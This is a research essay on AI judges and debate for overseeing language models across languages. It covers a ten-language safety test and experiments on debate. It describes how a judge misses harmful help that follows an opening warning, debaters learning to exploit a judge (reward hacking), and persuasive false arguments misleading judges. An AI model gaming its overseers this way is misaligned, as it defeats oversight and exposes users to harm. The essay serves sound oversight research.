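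Models may also repeat themselves more in some languages than in others. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had four models debate 71 motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Each debate had eight turns, and the models kept the same roles in every language. Lai used three language tools to measure how closely each new claim resembled the most similar earlier claim in its debate.

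Only Chinese differed consistently from English, with similarity scores 0.047 to 0.053 higher. The other four languages scored higher or lower than English depending on the tool. Asking the models for new arguments reduced repetition in every language but did not significantly narrow the gap between Chinese and English.

The same four models wrote both sets of debates, and Lai warns against drawing conclusions from them about how Chinese people argue, even though the result may resemble Kaplan's spiral. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English, the gap on the main tool shrank from 0.047 to 0.009, so most of the gap probably comes from how the tool represents Chinese. The score also correlates only weakly with human judgments of repetition (about 0.2), partly because a speaker has to return to a claim to rebut it.

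The experiment doesn't show why a small gap remains and didn't use a judge to train the models, so it neither supports nor contradicts the feedback loop. It does suggest that researchers should measure convergence in several languages and check whether their tools treat those languages alike.

### Whether convergence helps readers

Some convergence may be useful. An early claim can save readers time, as it did in Britt and Larson's experiment. AI suggestions also saved writers time in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, cutting the average time per text by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans. An Indian engineer who writes to an American client may, like the Finnish scientists in Connor's workshops, welcome help with what the reader expects.

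Critics can reply that the drawbacks fall mainly on Indian users. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Indians benefited less from the tool because each accepted suggestion sped up their writing less. That measure is doubtful, since Indians also accepted more suggestions and the total time saved did not differ reliably between the groups. The changes in content are a better reason for concern. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described the goddess they worshipped or the patterns they drew on the floor, while those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An American reader might find the AI-assisted text easier to follow but would learn less about Diwali from it.

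The case for convergence is therefore stronger for an argument's order than for its content. A head teacher loses little if every letter about phones in school puts its request in the first line. But if every letter also gives the same three reasons, the head teacher may never hear about a pupil who uses a phone to monitor diabetes.

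## Using AI judges for oversight in many countries

An AI judge that supervises another model often has to decide whether an answer is acceptable rather than how good it is. Companies can use such judges to filter answers before users see them, to test a model before release and to score its answers in training. When filtering, a judge can mistakenly let a harmful answer reach the user or block a harmless one and leave the user without help. In training, either mistake rewards the wrong behaviour.

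A high rate of agreement with human labels can hide these mistakes, because harmful answers are usually rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers in each of two languages, with 100 harmful answers per language, and the judge never rejects a harmless answer. If the judge misses 10 of the harmful answers in one language and 50 in the other, its accuracy is 99.9 percent in the first and 99.5 percent in the second. These figures are close, but speakers of the second language receive five times as many harmful answers.

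### Ten languages and one judge

AI safety institutes and similar government offices from eight countries and the European Union compared an AI judge with human reviewers in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The institutes put translated prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and, for most of the prompts, whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers then labelled the same replies.

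The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of labels in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 percent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the most common kind of disagreement, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The reply explained what the test requires and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted it, but the human reviewer thought so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

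The Japanese team published full counts for 800 replies, which show what kinds of mistakes the judge made. The table combines both models.

| Human label | Replies | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 111 | 52 | 59 (called acceptable) |
| Acceptable refusal | 376 | 217 | 159 (not recognized as a refusal) |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 313 | 313 | 0 |

The judge never rejected a reply that the reviewers accepted, and the Japanese team considered it promising as a screening tool. But it passed 59 of the 111 unacceptable replies, so it would be a poor filter on its own. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have increased their agreement with it. The institutes finished this work in early 2025, and a newer judge might do better.

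### Refusals that avoid saying no

Nearly three quarters of the disagreements in the Japanese table are about refusals, and indirect phrasing may be part of the reason. Vij and colleagues observe that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection, which speakers would find impolite. All four languages are among the six with the most disagreement. The researchers don't connect these two facts in their general findings, but they do in the section on Farsi. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones tended to explain first and decline later. The judge failed to detect Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning of a reply, and it often missed even explicit ones in the middle.

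This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing how an AI judge responds to a late main point. The order also resembles that of the Chinese letters that give reasons before a request. But the Farsi evidence is one reviewer's observation, without counts, and the judge may simply have understood Farsi less well than English.

The results for the other languages are mixed. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed on acceptability in 97 percent of cases but disagreed about refusals in 8 percent, which fits the idea that indirect wording confused the judge. In Kiswahili, however, the judge counted more replies as refusals than people did, though it missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Telugu and Mandarin also had high rates of disagreement, although Vij and colleagues don't list them among the languages that avoid direct rejection. Japanese politeness can't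 fully explain the Japanese results, because 62 percent of the outputs on these prompts were in English.

The human labels are also uncertain. The instructions defined refusals as only outright ones, such as "sorry I cannot help with that", so reviewers who counted a polite hint as a refusal may have used a broader definition than the judge. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again.

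Still, both of the judge's main errors could come from relying too heavily on the opening of a reply. Such a judge would be misled by an early warning even if harmful help followed, and would miss a refusal that came after an explanation. Researchers could test this by moving only the sentence that declines the request. If this is the cause, training on the judge's refusal labels could teach models to open with a blunt "I can't" in languages where people find this rude, and the feedback loop between judges, models and writers could then spread this way of refusing.

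### Debate before a judge

Reviewers can label a reply about hair and DNA because they understand it, but they may be unable to label an answer about advanced science, where the model is more capable than they are. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models in such cases. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because an honest opponent can show the judge where it fails. If one model argues that a phone ban reduced interruptions by a third, the other might point out that teachers stopped recording interruptions halfway through the term, and the judge would only have to check the dates in one notebook.

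The proposal has some mathematical support. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes a result showing that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems thought to include many the judge could never solve alone. This result assumes that the judge gets the final check right, but a judge who is swayed by how a debater writes may get it wrong.

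Two sets of experiments in 2024 differed on how well debate works. Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and more accurate still when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains across a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with a single adviser may also overstate the benefit of debate because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the adviser in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

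Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, reducing the share of incorrect solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken and relied on its word. A judge that does little checking has to decide mostly by how convincing the critic sounds.

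People seem to gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct answer from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

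These experiments provide little evidence about judges from different writing traditions. Khan and colleagues used English reading passages, Elasky and colleagues used code and puzzles, and Carro and colleagues varied the judges and the rules of debate but not the debaters' style. Lai ran debates in six languages, but measured repetition instead of having anyone decide who was right.

### Whether truth keeps its advantage

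In a simple model, a judge's taste in style affects the odds when only one debater adopts the style the judge prefers. Suppose an honest debater beats a dishonest one 70 percent of the time when both write in the same style, which is odds of 7 to 3. If both adopt the judge's favourite style, the odds stay the same. If only the dishonest debater adopts it and this halves the honest one's odds, the honest debater wins 54 percent of the time. If it cuts the odds to a third of their original value, the honest debater wins only 44 percent of the time, and training on these verdicts would reward dishonesty more often than honesty.

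In most experiments, the two debaters are copies of one model, so both should be equally able to put their claim first or use headings. Models also seem ready to adapt to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) found that models tended to defend positions that suited the judge's persona instead of those they had favoured before the debate. If they adapt their style as readily, a judge's preference for an early thesis should do little to make its verdicts less accurate, though it would make every debate sound alike.

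A preference for firm claims is more dangerous, because honest debaters can't always satisfy it. If the best evidence comes from one neighbouring school, an honest debater has to say that the ban will "perhaps" help, while a dishonest one can say it will help. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that persuasive arguments for false answers could lead open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters into confident mistakes. These models are small, so the result may not apply to the strongest judges.

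Training can make the problem better or worse. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate reduces such exploitation, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. So debate may well be safer than having a judge score answers without a debate, even if the judge favours one style of argument.

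The claim that truth has the advantage in debate therefore seems likely to hold when judges prefer something both sides can provide without changing what they claim, but it is much less secure when judges prefer certainty. Researchers could test this by having honest and dishonest debaters each argue both firmly and cautiously, in several languages, before the same judges.

### Separate pass marks and local panels

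Developers can set a different pass mark for each language, which would reduce gaps such as the 43-point difference in acceptance rates between translations of the same answers. This works if the judge is too generous or too strict in a language, but not if it can't tell good answers from bad ones in that language. It also doesn't help if the judge marks down answers that state their thesis late, because writers who state it early and writers who state it late face the same pass mark if they use the same language.

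It also requires a lot of labelled examples. To estimate a miss rate of about 10 percent to within 3 points, reviewers need nearly 400 harmful answers. If 14 percent of replies are unacceptable, as in the Japanese data, reviewers would have to label about 2,800 replies to find 400, and then repeat the work in every other language.

Those labels should come from a local reference panel, but many researchers don't use one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* examined 33 studies that used AI judges beyond English. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human labels or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight studies had no such check, including three that used AI judges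 on text in languages with little training data.

The survey recommends that researchers report which population their human raters represent and how well they know the language and the subject. A local panel must also be large enough to show disagreement within a community. In the joint test, the Farsi and Telugu labels each came from one person.

### Changing the instructions

Telling the judge to score soundness separately from style is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Yin told judges not to favour language, length, politeness or formatting unless it was directly relevant, and more than 10 percent of their verdicts still changed when the answers were in another language. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was told to ignore speaking style and rhetoric. It was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions, and it favoured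 the side opposing the motion in 71.7 percent of 60 debates, even though the topics were meant to be balanced. The researchers couldn't explain this.

It may be better to ask AI judges about something that doesn't depend on style, such as whether a reply gives the user harmful help. Whether a reply refuses is partly a question of wording. In the Japanese data, the judge disagreed with people about acceptability on 7 percent of replies and about refusals on 20 percent. Some of that difference arises because unacceptable replies were rare. The judge still missed half of them, so changing the question would not completely solve the problem.

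Developers also can't assume that a prompt that works for one judge will work for another. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine ways of prompting four open models in 27 languages. When they translated the instructions into the language of the text, Gemma scored the same texts 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse scored them 0.32 points lower. The table shows how closely the scores from four of the methods matched human ratings of machine translations, mostly involving African languages (rank correlation, where 1 is perfect).

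| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the judge an expert role | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Instructions in English | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Instructions in the text's language | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Judge first translates the text into English | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Instructions in the text's own language worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so clumsy wording may explain part of the effect. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the most consistent scores across languages but not always the best agreement with people. Developers who choose a prompt for its consistency could therefore get a less accurate judge.

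### Restating arguments in a common form

Developers could also have a model restate every argument before the judge sees it, for instance as a claim followed by its reasons and the strength of the evidence. Versions A and B of the phone argument would then look almost the same, and the judge could not mark one down for stating its thesis late. This should help a judge pass the invariance test, but none of these studies tried it on arguments.

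The closest evidence comes from judges that rated translations. For every judge in the table, translating the texts into English first gave the lowest or second-lowest agreement with human ratings. This result is discouraging, but translating a translation again removes some of what the judge is supposed to rate. Restating an argument should do less damage if the judge only has to rate its reasons.

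The greater risk is that the restating model changes the argument. It could drop a hedge, add a connection the writer never made, or discard the third part of a *ki-sho-ten-ketsu* argument as irrelevant. This might help writers with weak reasons and hurt those who argue subtly. The method also requires an extra model call for every text and checks of sample restatements against the originals. It seems best suited to judging whether an argument is sound, and poorly suited to judging whether a letter will persuade its readers.

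### More judges

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote costs three times as much as using one judge and is still right only 70 percent of the time.

AI judges often share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three or four judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any dataset. The study also examined 83 confident mistakes by Jev, a model that returns the probability of each verdict instead of writing a reply. The median of three other judges gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Carro and colleagues also found no significant improvement from adding AI judges, although weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to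 65.3 percent.

Letting AI judges talk to one another can make their judgments worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a judge with a more structured or dominant writing style may persuade the others with a weak argument. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, correct judges in the minority adopted the majority's view more often than incorrect judges in the minority did. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so model diversity seems to matter.

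Judges from different companies or countries may still share cultural biases. American and Chinese models gave similar ratings to pictures of food and clothing, and five models from different companies wrote similar essays. Before using a panel, developers could have each judge score the same argument written in two styles, then check whether the judges differ in how much they favor one style over the other.

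### Human reviewers

Local readers notice problems that AI judges miss. *JuICE* (2026) is a collection of 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers helped mark the cultural and linguistic errors in it. One story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but an Indonesian reader would associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An AI judge that only checks facts would pass the story because nothing in it is false.

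Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten AI judges, found 55 percent of the errors that humans had marked, and 46 percent of the passages it flagged were among those errors. The six best judges each found 38 to 69 percent of the wrong facts about a culture, but only 19 to 31 percent of the places where a text lacked context that a local reader would consider essential. The researchers kept an error only if every human who checked it agreed, so some passages counted as false alarms may have been real errors that one checker missed.

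Giving Gemma 4 definitions and examples of each kind of error helped a little. It found 39 percent of errors instead of 34 percent but raised more false alarms, so its F1 score, which accounts for both, rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. *JuICE* tests cultural content and tone rather than the structure of arguments, but it suggests that a longer rubric can't replace readers who know the culture.

Reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers usually have to choose which replies reviewers read. Reviewers who saw only the replies that the judge flagged would have missed all 59 unacceptable Japanese replies that it passed. Those 59 were among the 531 replies that the judge had labelled as acceptable but not as refusals, so a reviewer reading a random sample of that group would have found about one unacceptable reply in every nine. Other judges may make different mistakes, so developers need to check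 a random sample of every kind of verdict.

### One standard or several

A single standard makes results easier to compare and audit. A regulator can read one rubric, rerun one test and see whether a model is safer in English than in French. If each office follows its own standard, a difference in acceptance rates may come from the reviewers instead of the model. In the joint test, for example, the English and French replies to a question about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French reviewer thought the reply was specific enough to act on.

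However, a common standard can be wrong for the people it is supposed to protect. One prompt in the Cantonese test involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewer assessed the replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so a request that was meant to be harmful was lawful there. Style can matter too, because a refusal that people find insulting may drive them to a less careful model.

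An AI judge that follows local standards may also accept weak evidence. French students in Hornikx's experiment responded about as much to a professor from the wrong field as to one from the right field. A judge trained to predict their reactions would learn to give both professors about equal credit, even though the students recognized that one was more of an expert. Developers can reduce this risk by asking local panels which evidence is better as well as which argument convinced them.

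The most workable compromise seems to be a common standard for whether reasons support a claim and whether a reply gives harmful help, with local standards for wording and for questions that depend on local law. Developers would publish both scores so that readers could tell a low mark for tone from a low mark for reasoning. This takes more work than producing a single score, and wording is sometimes hard to separate from substance. For example, one prompt in the joint test was about denying girls an education. The English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi reply said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The reviewer accepted the Farsi reply under the guidelines but worried that it could reinforce the belief, a problem that a judge would have missed if it treated all indirectness as good manners.
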